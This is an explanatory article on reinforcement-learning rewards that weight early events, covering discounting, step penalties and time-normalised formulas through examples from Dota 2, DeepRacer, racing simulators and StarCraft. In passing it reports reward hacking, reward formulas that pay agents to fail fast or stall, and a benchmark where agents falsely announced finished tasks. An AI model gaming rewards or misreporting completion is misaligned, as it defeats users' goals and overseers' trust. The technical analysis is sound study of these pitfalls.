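# Reward functions that favour early events: time-normalised rewards and the behaviour they teach

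## Why designers put time into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Designers often make this score depend on time. They may divide the amount achieved by the time it took, which gives a time-normalised reward. They may also give less weight to later gains, or reduce the reward for a task the later it finishes. Many of these formulas have early weighting, meaning that the same progress adds more to the score if it comes sooner. Such a reward can teach a program to work fast, but it can also teach it to rush.

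### How a reward becomes behaviour

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes its situation and takes an action, and its surroundings respond with a new situation and a reward, which may be zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, today usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to end. The return is the total reward of an episode, with any weighting by time applied.

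Over many training episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they led to a higher return than expected, and less likely if they led to a lower one. The policy gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a high return. If two ways of behaving earn the same return, the reward gives the agent no reason to favour either.

Take a maze in which escape pays 1 and everything else pays 0. A policy that gets out after 20 steps has a return of 1, and so does a policy that wanders for 200 steps first. The agent has no incentive to hurry, as the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out for undiscounted rewards in general. One remedy is to charge the agent 1 for every step, so that the returns from step charges become −20 and −200. Another is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0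 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here G is the return and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.99, an escape after 20 steps is worth about 0.82 and an escape after 200 steps about 0.13. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, so both escapes are worth the same.

### Levels, increments and the goal behind them

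A reward can be based on the current level of a quantity or on its increment, the change from one step to the next. In a bank account, the balance is the level and a deposit is an increment.

Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a standard exercise in which a simulated robot learns to run, rewards changes in the robot's position. The forward reward at each step is the distance the robot has just moved, dx, divided by the time between actions, dt, which is 0.05 seconds by default. A step that carries the robot 0.1 metres forward therefore earns 2. A robot that stands still earns no forward reward, however far it is from the start. The exercise also deducts a small penalty for large forces at the joints.

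Every step lasts 0.05 seconds, so dividing by time only multiplies the distance covered in each step by 20. Without discounting, the forward rewards therefore add up to 20 times the total distance, whether the robot covered it early or late. The robot learns to run fast because each episode lasts only 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

With discounting, a run that improves early can score higher than one that improves later, even if both end at the same error. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that edit compact summaries of the shape of data. One possible reward for an edit is the drop in an error measure J from one step to the next. Without discounting, the intermediate values of J cancel, so the rewards over an episode add up to the total improvement. If the error falls from 10 to 7, then to 6, then to 2, the rewards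 are 3, 1 and 4, which sum to 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the return is 3 + 0.9 + 3.24 = 7.14. If the same gains came in the order 4, 1, 3, the return would be 7.33. The simplest alternative in the paper is a single reward at the end, based on the final value of J.

The intended goal is what the designer wants, and the reward function measures something the designer hopes will lead to it. The two can differ widely, as they did in OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. The goal was to win. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists a reward of 5 for a win, but also 0.006 for each unit of gold gained, along with amounts for changes in health, damaged buildings and much else. On those weights, a player earns as much reward from gaining about 830 units of gold as from winning, and keeps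 that reward even after spending or losing the gold. An agent that found a way to accumulate such rewards while losing matches would be reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal.

### Four reasons for bringing time in

In some work, delay is itself a problem. The AI company MiniMax, announcing its model M2.5, called completion speed "a practical necessity" in a world of deadlines, and took completion time into account in training. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the average run time fell from 31.3 minutes with the earlier M2.1 to 22.8 minutes. The reward does not explain the whole drop. MiniMax also cites faster text generation and parallel tool calls, and the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) fell by only about 5%.

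Evaluators put time into their scores for the same reason. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on research tasks, includes a measure that gives more credit to better and earlier solutions. Agents that carried their experience from one task to the next reached good solutions sooner, but agents that started afresh each time often caught up near the deadline. A score taken only at the deadline would have hidden much of that difference. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wants. According to *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, the fastest reply seems preferable on a closed-book question, but a user who grants an hour for open-ended optimisation probably wants the agent to use it.

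Designers also put time into a reward to limit the cost of computing. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) observes that a reward that checks only the final answer is the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. The paper is about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. With no signal in favour of brevity, the chains run to thousands of tokens, and each token adds to the cost. Counting steps does not always capture that cost, because standard reinforcement learning treats every action as if it took one unit of time. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, object that this fails for agents that write and run machine-learning programs, where a single action may load data or train a model and take any length of time. They therefore penalise each action according to the time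 it takes.

Designers also put time into a reward because agents learn more easily from rewards that come soon. Pignatelli (2023) explains in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when feedback is late and noisy, an agent struggles to tell outcomes its decisions caused from those that happened by chance. OpenAI gave the same reason for its long list of Dota rewards. In a small trial, its researchers removed the list and based the reward only on winning or losing. The agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more experience.

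A penalty for each step can speed up learning. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, placed an agent at the opposite end of a 60-state corridor from the goal, with γ = 0.95. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, its discounted value at the start is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, and wasting one step lowers that by a twentieth, about 0.0024. The agent must detect that difference to learn which way to go. If every step instead gives a penalty of 1, a wasted step adds one more penalty, which is about 0.0485 after discounting, so the difference is twenty times as large. The agent learned faster with the step penalty.

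The result agrees with a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which rests on a different mechanism. An agent that starts with all its estimates at zero, and receives zero until it reaches the goal, can only wander at random, and its learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. A penalty for each step makes every action already tried look worse than the untried ones, which directs the agent's exploration, and the number of steps it needs then grows only polynomially. Neither result involves a conflict between speed and success, since the fastest route through a corridor with no hazards is also the best one.

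Discount factors often serve the same purpose. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the real objective is often a plain sum, such as the total score in a game, and that designers add the discount only to make the optimisation tractable. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested this on simulated robots whose goal was an undiscounted total. They varied only the discount factor of the critic, the part of the learner that predicts future reward, over five values from 0.95 to 1, and the best value was always below 1.

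Discounting helps partly by reducing noise, because a sum over a long future collects the randomness of every reward in it, and discounting shrinks the distant ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that with a discount factor of 1, giving the critic extra samples of what might happen next significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks, although the samples should have helped or at least done no harm. With a factor of 0.99, the extra samples had roughly the expected effect. This suggests that a network generalises worse when it has to predict the whole undiscounted future. However, pairing an undiscounted goal with a discounted critic biases the learning, and it remains an open problem what exactly this combination optimises. Since designers may discount to make learning easier, a γ below 1 in their code is weak evidence that they wanted speed.

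OpenAI Five's designers had another reason to favour early rewards, which was to offset the growth in rewards over a match of Dota 2. A character who struggles to kill one weak enemy at the start can later kill many with a single stroke. The late game therefore produces far more reward, positive and negative, and according to OpenAI the learning would otherwise have concentrated on it and ignored the opening. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the match began, which reduces rewards by about 5% a minute. Gold that would earn a reward of 1 at the start earns 0.6 after ten minutes and about 0.22 after thirty.

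### Speed alone, or speed at the cost of success

Suppose an agent can learn either of two plans for the same task. The quick plan takes 10 steps and succeeds 60% of the time, while the careful plan takes 50 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. Each plan always runs for its full length, and success can come only at the last step. Different time-based rewards rank the plans differently.

The plan a designer should prefer also depends on the consequences of failure, which step counts and success rates don't measure. There is a strong case for the quick plan if a failed attempt does no harm and can be retried at once, but a weak one if a failure wipes a customer's database. A designer who picks a formula because it is familiar chooses between the plans without considering these consequences.

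The central question about all such rewards is when they make an agent faster without making it less likely to succeed. An agent that stops walking into walls gets faster and loses nothing. But *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports, from earlier experiments, that a naive penalty on length often makes reasoning models reason substantially worse. The paper says this is partly because a fixed penalty doesn't account for how hard a problem is, and hard problems need more thought.

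An agent may finish quickly because it works efficiently or because it stops too early, and its speed alone does not show which. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave agents three hours for each of 77 long computer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of them, 34 within the first hour, and it also solved the most when every model had the same 50 steps. The quickest model in this test was therefore also the most capable. Yet the fast models also announced too early that they had finished, and across all the models 92% of such announcements came in runs that never passed the check. These results describe models after training and do not link the false announcements to any reward for speed, but they do show that the same system can both work efficiently and stop too early.

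In the extreme case, a time penalty can lead an agent to pursue speed instead of success. Tian and Yang noticed that under their time penalty, a program that crashed on its first line would score better than any real attempt that failed later, because both earned nothing and the crash used almost no time. They fixed this by giving every failed program the penalty for the full time limit, plus a fixed penalty of 10, so the agent gained nothing by failing quickly.

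## How much weight each formula gives to each moment

Two rewards that involve time can look alike in code but teach different behaviour. One way to compare them is to see how the weight of an increment changes from step to step. This weight is the amount the return rises when the agent makes one unit of progress at a given step. If the weight falls as the episode goes on, the reward has early weighting.

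### Five formulas over the same episode

An episode of T steps has increments d(1), d(2), …, d(T). The cumulative change starts at P(0) = 0, and after t steps it is P(t) = d(1) + … + d(t).

The simplest reward is the final change, P(T). This is the sum of all the increments, so an increment at any step s has a weight of 1. Rewarding each increment as it happens, as Half Cheetah does with distance, gives the same total and the same weights.

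Suppose the reward at each step is instead the current level, P(t). Progress made at step s then counts towards the reward at that step and every later one, so it is counted T − s + 1 times. This weights early progress strongly, even though the formula has no explicit time term. Designers often want this. A heating system that warms a house by six o'clock instead of nine gives the owner three more hours of warmth.

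A time-normalised version pays P(t)/t at every step, the cumulative change divided by the time elapsed. Progress made at step s again counts in every payment from then on, but each later payment divides it by a larger number. Its weight is

1/s + 1/(s+1) + … + 1/T = H(T) − H(s−1)

where H(n) is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H(0) is 0. In an episode of three steps the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. In longer episodes the weight is roughly ln(T/s), the natural logarithm of T/s, although this runs too low for the first few steps.

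A designer might also divide each increment by its own time, making the reward d(t)/t. An increment at time s then counts only once, with a weight of 1/s. Discounting instead gives the increment a weight of γ^s if the first step counts as one step of delay. Starting the count at zero would multiply every weight by the same number, which doesn't affect the comparison.

For an episode of 100 steps, the weights are:

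| Reward | Weight at step s | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final change divided by T | 1/T | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Level, at every step | T − s + 1 | 100 | 91 | 51 | 1 |
| Cumulative change divided by elapsed time, at every step | H(T) − H(s−1) | 5.19 | 2.36 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Each increment divided by its own time | 1/s | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
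| Discounted increments, γ = 0.99 | γ^s | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Discounted increments, γ = 0.9 | γ^s | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying a row by a constant does not change any preference between policies. When the reward at every step is cumulative change divided by elapsed time, progress at step 1 counts about 519 times as much as progress at step 100, and the first 19 steps carry half of the total weight. With discounting at γ = 0.99, progress at step 1 counts only 2.7 times as much as at step 100.

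The weights apply to losses as well as gains, so early weighting can reward a temporary gain. Suppose an agent gains one unit at step 1 and loses it at step 50. A reward for the final change gives a total of zero, since the agent ends where it started. The repeated ratio gives 5.19 − 0.71 = 4.48, compared with 5.19 if the agent had never lost the unit. Discounting with γ = 0.99 gives about 0.38.

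### Dividing once and dividing at every step

If every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, dividing the final change by 100 shrinks all returns equally and leaves their ranking the same. An agent that gains 80 units early still ties with one that gains 80 units late. The division matters only if the reward has another part that the designer leaves undivided. For instance, a crash penalty of 5 would outweigh an 80-unit gain, which is now worth only 0.8. Early gains get more weight when the designer gives the ratio of change to time as a reward repeatedly during the episode.

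When the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, a single division by T can also reward finishing sooner, because P(T)/T is the average speed. Within the episode, an early unit is still worth as much as a late one. But an agent that gains 30 units in its first 10 steps receives a reward of 3 if it ends the episode there, and only 2 if it carries on to reach 100 units at step 50. The agent therefore has an incentive to stop while its average is high, unless the designer makes the reward depend on finishing the task.

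Xu, Kuang and colleagues (2018), in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, used another reward that arrives once, at the end, and depends on a duration the agent can influence. Their program, LastOrder, plays the strategy game StarCraft and decides what to build and when to attack. Its reward is

γ^(game time) × (own score − enemy score) / (the larger of the two scores)

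The game engine computes the scores from each side's buildings, units and resources. Suppose the time factor is 0.8 for a short game and 0.4 for a long one. A win by 1,000 to 500 then gives a reward of 0.40 in the short game and 0.20 in the long one, while a defeat by the same margin gives −0.40 or −0.20. The program therefore does best by winning early or, if it must lose, by losing late. Delaying defeat may be reasonable in StarCraft, since a longer game leaves more time to recover, but the same formula would also encourage an agent to prolong a task in which failure is certain.

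The reward helped LastOrder learn. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the program won about 0% of its training games against Ximp, an opponent with a solid early defence and a powerful mid-game attack. The replacement removed both the time factor and the score comparison, so this result does not show that the time factor itself helped. With the full reward, LastOrder learned a slow strategy against Ximp, expanding its economy, fending off the attack and winning late.

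### A lap that pays more when it is slower

Rewarding a ratio at every step can cause problems when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Suppose a car must cover 100 units to finish a lap, and the episode ends at the finish line. At every step, the car receives a reward equal to its progress so far divided by the number of steps so far, with no discounting.

A car at a steady speed of 2 has covered 2t units after t steps, so its reward is 2 at every step. It finishes the lap in 50 steps, for a total of 100. A car at a steady speed of 1 gets a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, which is also 100. Any steady speed gives the same total, since driving half as fast halves the reward per step and doubles the number of steps. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer a fast steady lap to a slow one, even though it appears to reward speed.

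Now let the car drive at speed 2 for 25 steps, which takes it halfway and earns 50, and then slow to speed 1 for the other 50 steps. After the sprint the average is still close to 2, and it falls only gradually. At step t of the slow half the car receives 1 + 25/t, more than its current speed. Those 50 steps bring in

50 + 25 × (H(75) − H(25)) ≈ 77

and the lap earns about 127. In the reverse order the slow start drags down the average for the rest of the lap, and the car earns about 80.

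| Lap | Steps to finish | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 2 throughout | 50 | 100 |
| Speed 1 throughout | 100 | 100 |
| Speed 2 to halfway, then speed 1 | 75 | 127 |
| Speed 1 to halfway, then speed 2 | 75 | 80 |
| Speed 2 to halfway, then speed 0.5 | 125 | 160 |

The lap with the highest total reward in the table is also the slowest. Early weighting explains why the two 75-step laps earn different amounts, but not why both sprinting laps earn more than the fastest lap. They can earn more only if the agent can also collect extra reward by staying on the track longer. If the designer stopped every episode after 50 steps, the steady car would earn 100, the car that sprinted and slowed to speed 1 about 92, and the car that started slowly 50, which is the right order.

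Discounting can also change which lap scores higher. With γ = 0.99, the lap that slows to speed 1 still scores higher than the steady fast lap, about 93 to 79. With γ = 0.9, the steady lap scores slightly higher, 19.9 to 19.8.

### Progress and steps in AWS DeepRacer

Hobbyists have trained cars on rewards of this kind. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, created DeepRacer, a small self-driving car that people train in simulation with reward functions they write themselves. Its documentation lists the quantities a reward function can use, including "progress", the percentage of the track completed, and "steps", the number of steps taken so far.

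An AWS sample function, meant to show how to use progress and steps, combines the two in one reward. It gives 1 at every step and adds 10 at every hundredth step if the car is ahead of the pace needed to finish in 300 steps, so the bonus depends on whether progress divided by steps exceeds a threshold. But the 1 per step also rewards the car for taking longer. At a steady pace, a car that completes the lap in 150 steps collects 150 plus one bonus, or 160, while one that takes 290 steps collects 290 plus two bonuses, or 310. The slower lap therefore collects almost twice as much reward in total, though a discount factor would shrink the difference.

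A reply to the post *updated reward function to speed up but not working as expected*, on AWS's question-and-answer site, explains how such a bonus can fail. The user's code compared progress, which runs from 0 to 100, with a fraction that runs from 0 to 1, so the car received the bonus at almost any speed. The person who replied also doubted that a bonus of 10 every 50 steps would have had much effect. With DeepRacer's default discount factor of 0.9, the agent looks only about ten steps ahead, and a bonus of 10 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.05.

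One competitor paid the ratio itself at every step. The code in *Breaking in to the Top 10 of AWS Deepracer Competition*, an account of a race in May 2020, pays

2 × progress × speed² / steps

from the tenth step on, as long as all the wheels are on the track. The competitor wanted the car to earn more by finishing in fewer steps and at higher speed. The factor of speed² makes an important difference. In the imaginary lap, leaving out the constant 2 and the code's separate rules for the opening steps and for straight driving, the steady fast lap would earn 400, the lap that sprints and then slows to speed 1 would earn 277, and the reverse order 170. The fast lap now comes first, because slow steps pay so little that extra ones hardly help.

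The competitor judged this reward good enough for the top quarter of the leaderboard, but the best time it produced was 14 seconds, and the top ten required consistent laps under 10 seconds. The competitor then switched to a reward based on a racing line for that track.

Rewarding speed alone does not solve the problem. Chung (2020), in *A Short Ride on AWS DeepRacer 2020*, warns that a car rewarded for its speed at every step could circle forever, given enough room, and never finish. The sum of speeds is the distance driven, so without discounting, even a car that keeps to the track gets the same total reward for a lap at any speed. Chung also tried rewarding speed only on the straights, but could not shorten lap times that way either.

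### Racing rewards closer to lap time

A designer who wants the shortest total time can base the reward directly on time. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) rewards the agent after each lap with a constant minus the lap time, and uses γ = 1. Every race has a fixed number of laps, so the constant adds the same amount to every return, and the race with the shortest total time has the highest return. Saving two seconds on any lap adds 2 to the return.

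That reward works there because each decision covers a whole lap. A program that steers a car many times a second would receive such a reward only after many decisions. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) therefore rewards the distance gained along the centre of the track in the last step. It adds a large reward for completing a lap and penalties for failures such as leaving the track or making too little progress. Without discounting, the distance rewards over a completed lap add up to the length of the track, whether the lap was fast or slow, so the incentive to drive fast has to come from something else, such as a discount factor or a time limit.

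*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relies on the discount factor, γ. It too rewards each increment of progress around the course, and it argues that maximising this reward comes close to minimising lap time if γ is high enough. A lower γ makes it easier to connect rewards with the actions that earned them, but biases the car towards short-term gains. To counter that bias, the designers also penalised wall contact, based on the car's kinetic energy.

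On the imaginary lap, discounted increments give a better ranking than the repeated ratio, but they can still favour a slower lap. With γ = 0.99 and the first step undiscounted, the steady 50-step lap earns 79.0, and the 75-step lap that sprints and then slows to speed 1 earns 75.2. A steady 70-step lap earns 72.2, which is less than the 75-step lap earns even though it finishes sooner.

With γ raised to 0.999, the slower lap still scores higher, 97.0 to 96.6. Discounting rewards the agent for making progress early on average, and the car that sprints first reaches most points of the track sooner even though it finishes later. If the episode ends at the finish line, a γ close to 1 makes the error small but does not remove it. If both cars instead keep repeating the same laps for a long fixed period, the faster car covers more ground and earns more reward.

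### Weights that fall with the clock

OpenAI Five multiplies rewards by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. If a player's typical earnings rise by two thirds every ten minutes, this factor exactly offsets the growth, and each phase of the match offers the same total reward. If earnings grow faster, the late game still offers the most reward.

The factor also makes gold worth less relative to winning as a match goes on, because it does not apply to the reward for winning. A match lasts roughly 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By then the factor has fallen to about 0.10, so it takes about 8,300 units of gold to equal the reward for a win, up from 830 at the start.

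For any single decision, the ordinary discount matters more than the clock factor. In OpenAI's small trial of different rewards, the standard version had a horizon of 180 seconds, so discounting cut a reward three minutes away to about 37% of its value. The clock factor falls by only 14% in three minutes. It mainly affects how much each phase of the match contributes to learning.

The version of the agent trained only on wins and losses seemed to play the opening worse and coordinate its fights better near the end. That fits OpenAI's worry that learning would neglect the early game. But the trial also removed all the smaller rewards and lengthened the horizon to an hour, so it does not isolate the effect of the clock factor.

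Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, used a gentler form of early weighting. Their agent controls the accelerator and brake of a simulated car on a straight road of 150 metres, behind two vehicles that brake periodically. At each step it receives

(3 + 2 × (1 − t/t_max)) × v

where t_max is the time limit and v is how much closer the car came to its destination in that step. The weight of a metre falls in a straight line from 5 at the start to 3 at the limit. The agent also receives a bonus for arriving and a penalty for a collision, for running out of time or for failing to set off soon enough.

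Grabowsky and colleagues added the falling term to make the car finish quickly, and the constant 3 to allow for times when a slow vehicle ahead forces it to brake. They also wanted to stop the agent from waiting until the other vehicles had cleared the road.

Without discounting, the constant adds 3 × 150 = 450 to the reward for every completed drive, fast or slow, so it doesn't change how those drives rank. At a steady speed, a drive that takes half the time limit earns 675 before the bonus, and one that only just beats the limit earns 600. Without the constant, they would earn 225 and 150, and the gap would still be 75. But the constant does make each extra metre worth more relative to the fixed penalty for a collision, which gives the agent more reason to keep moving and less reason to be cautious.

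All the agents in the study learned from this one reward, so the study doesn't show what the falling term contributed. The experiments varied what the car could see. Unreliable perception made it drive defensively, and signalling the unreliability to it generally made it faster. A weight that depends on t also assumes that the agent has some way to track the time.

### Dividing by the wait since the last action

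Elapsed time need not run from the start of the episode. Di Gioia (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, studied an agent that decides how long to wait, between 10 and 300 seconds, before it acts again. Acting too often wastes computation, and acting too late means missing changes. After each wait the agent observes the change in a score for health and success, which Di Gioia calls wellbeing. The reward has three parts:

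- twice the change in wellbeing, divided by the wait in seconds
- if wellbeing fell, a spacing bonus of 1.5 times the size of the fall, multiplied by the wait as a fraction of 60 seconds
- a measure of how far the agent's predictions of the future diverge, divided by the wait.

Dividing by the latest wait does not give more weight to events early in the episode. A gain of 0.1 after a 10-second wait adds 0.02 whether it comes in the first minute or the tenth hour. The division favours short waits, and the spacing bonus counteracts this when the agent is overloaded.

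Di Gioia adds the spacing bonus because of the agent's simple learning rule, which raises the weights of active features, such as fatigue, after a good outcome and lowers them after a bad one. A tired agent should wait longer. But if the reward is just the change in wellbeing, an overloaded agent gets a negative reward, the rule lowers the weight on fatigue, and the agent waits less the next time it is tired. A standard policy-gradient rule would also account for whether the wait was longer or shorter than the policy predicted, so a bad outcome after an unusually short wait would lead to longer waits. The bonus therefore compensates for a flaw in the learning rule as much as for one in the reward.

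As a side effect, the spacing bonus can make a fall in wellbeing more rewarding than a rise. Leaving aside the part for diverging predictions, a rise of 0.1 after 60 seconds earns about 0.003. A fall of 0.2 after the same wait loses about 0.007 through the first part but earns 0.3 through the bonus, so its net reward is nearly 90 times that of the rise. The bonus exceeds the loss for every permitted wait. This does no harm in Di Gioia's simulation, because wellbeing changes by chance and the agent cannot cause the changes, but an agent that could make its own situation worse would have a reason to do so.

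To test the reward, Di Gioia replaced it with a simpler one based mainly on the change in wellbeing. Efficiency, measured as successes per second of waiting, fell by 15.1%, from 0.0290 to 0.0246, averaged over three runs. This is weak support for the original reward, because the full system scored only 0.0162 in a separate comparison over five runs, and that difference between comparisons is far larger than the drop from changing the reward.

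The simulation also doesn't penalise hurrying, because an action's success depends on chance overload and the task's priority, not on how long the agent waited. An agent that always waited the minimum of 10 seconds, with the usual success rate of about 79%, would score about 0.079, well above the full system. A higher score may therefore only mean that the agent waited less.

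## What the agent must know about the clock

A reward divided by elapsed time depends on the clock, which the agent may be unable to observe. Suppose a car's reward at each step is its distance from the start divided by the number of steps so far. If the car is 9 units from the start and drives 1 unit forward, it earns 10/5 = 2 at step 5 but 10/500 = 0.02 at step 500. If the agent observes only its position, nothing in its observations accounts for this hundredfold difference in reward for the same action.

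### Why a hidden clock confuses learning

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, which means that the next situation and reward depend only on the current situation and action. In *Topological Experience Replay*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a reward because it lacked this property. They trained agents on MiniGrid, a set of small maze tasks that by default give a smaller reward for reaching the goal the later the agent arrives. The agents saw the whole map but not the history, so the researchers replaced this reward with −1 for every step and a bonus at the goal. An agent still gets a higher total reward by finishing sooner, but no single reward depends on the step number.

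*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agent misjudges future reward when time matters but the agent cannot observe it. Situations that differ only in time look identical, so the agent's estimate settles on an average of conflicting values. If the car makes its move at step 5 half the time and at step 500 the other half, the average reward is 1.01, which is wrong in both cases. The average also shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. If the car learns to arrive sooner, the same move earns more even though the task has not changed, and experience stored earlier in training becomes misleading.

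The confusion is often mild. Pardo and colleagues note that observations may contain clues to the time, such as the distance covered, and that a low discount factor limits the damage. A car that always drives at the same speed could work out the time from its position. Position becomes a less reliable clue when the car tries different speeds, as it must to learn which is best.

### Adding the clock and the running total

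The remedy is to add the missing quantities to the agent's observations, which for a reward of P(t)/t are the step count t and the running total P(t). The agent cannot always infer the total from the current level, since a robot at the 50-metre mark may have started at 0 or at 40. Once the agent observes both numbers, the reward for a given increment no longer depends on quantities it cannot observe.

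Pardo and colleagues gave their agents one extra input, the time remaining, scaled between −1 and 1. If every episode has the same limit, elapsed time carries the same information. If the limit varies, an agent with a time-normalised reward may need both, because elapsed time sets the size of the reward and remaining time determines what the agent can still achieve.

A clock also gives the agent more to learn. A maze with 100 squares has 100 situations without a clock and 50,000 with a clock that counts to 500. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) limits this growth in its timed reward machines, which are sets of rules that let a reward depend on clock readings. In one example, a simulated taxi must pick up its passenger by time 14. The taxi observes the clock, but all readings above the largest number in the rules count as the same value, because missing the deadline by 1 or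 by 50 makes no difference to the reward. A reward of P(t)/t has no such cut-off, but it changes more and more slowly as t grows, so capping the clock at a high value would cause only a small error.

### Paying the change in the average

Letting the agent see the clock makes the reward predictable, but P(t)/t still gives early events more weight. If the designer wants a high final average, P(T)/T, the simplest correct reward is that average, given once at time T, but then the agent must wait a long time for feedback.

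Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to pay at every step and still reward only the final value. It works for any objective computed from the whole sequence of rewards, such as their average or their maximum. At each step the agent receives the change in the objective. Let A(t) be the average so far, P(t)/t, with A(0) set to 0. The payment at step t is A(t) − A(t−1), and over an episode the payments add up to

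[A(1) − A(0)] + [A(2) − A(1)] + … + [A(T) − A(T−1)] = A(T)

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so the intermediate averages cancel, as the intermediate errors did when an agent received the drop in error at each step. The reward at step t also equals (d(t) − A(t−1))/t, so it is positive when the latest increment is above the average so far and negative when it is below.

The table compares the two rewards for an agent that gains 9 units in three steps.

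| Increments | Reward at each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | Average so far | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 1, 2, 6 | Average so far | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 6, 2, 1 | Change in the average | 6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 6 | Change in the average | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

When the reward at each step is the average, the early gains give more than twice the return of the late ones. When the reward is the change in the average, the return is 3 in both cases, which is the final average. On the imaginary 100-unit lap, this second reward would give 2 for the steady 50-step lap, 1.33 for either 75-step lap and 0.8 for the 125-step lap. The slowest lap would then have the lowest return, whereas it had the highest when the car received the average at every step.

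The construction keeps any faults of the objective, including the incentive to stop while the average is high. One more step that gains 2 units lowers the average by 0.09 if the agent has gained 30 units in 10 steps, but raises it by 0.09 if the agent has gained only 10. The agent has to observe the running total because the right choice about whether to stop depends on it.

Nägele and colleagues show how leaving out such information worsens results in a two-step problem where the goal is to make the smaller of two rewards as large as possible. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. If the first reward is 1, the expected minimum is 0.7 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, but if it is −1, the safe action is better, with −1 compared with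 −1.1 for the risky one. An agent that remembers the first reward can therefore achieve an average minimum of −0.15. An earlier method ignores the first reward, always chooses the safe action and averages −0.5.

One of their experiments uses the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance that divides the average return by its standard deviation, but none tests the plain average. Agents trained on the exact ratio reached 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for agents trained on a common approximation. In later test years they scored about the same, 0.51 and 0.53. The construction helped agents maximise the objective on their training data, but the gain did not carry over to new data.

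As before, discounting makes the cancellation inexact. With γ = 0.9 and the first reward undiscounted, the changes in the table add up to 3.39 for the early gains and 2.67 for the late ones, so the early gains again get some extra weight. Nägele and colleagues prove the equality for undiscounted episodes.

### Weights counted from the start or from now

The weights 1/s and γ^s, and the harmonic weights of the repeated average, all depend on the time since the start of the episode. An agent can also measure time from the moment it makes a decision, and the same weights can then lead to different behaviour.

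Psychologists and economists use hyperbolic discounting to describe human impatience. It multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + κD), where D is the delay from now and κ sets the degree of impatience. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A reward that divides each increment by the time at which it occurs has the same weights, but measures time from the start rather than from now.

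Suppose an agent can have 100 units at step 31 or 110 units at step 32. At step 1, counting steps from the start and counting them from the present give the same values, 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the 110. At step 31, an agent that counts from the start still compares 3.23 with 3.44, so it waits. An agent that counts from the present compares 100/1 = 100 with 110/2 = 55, so it takes the 100. It has abandoned its plan without learning anything new, which is called a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the same pattern in people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

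In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) trace the reversal to the effect of one extra step of delay. With κ = 1, an extra step halves the value of an immediate reward but multiplies the value of a reward nine steps away by 10/11. A reward of 100 in nine steps is therefore worth exactly as much as 110 in ten. The agent prefers the 110 when both rewards are further away and the 100 when they are closer.

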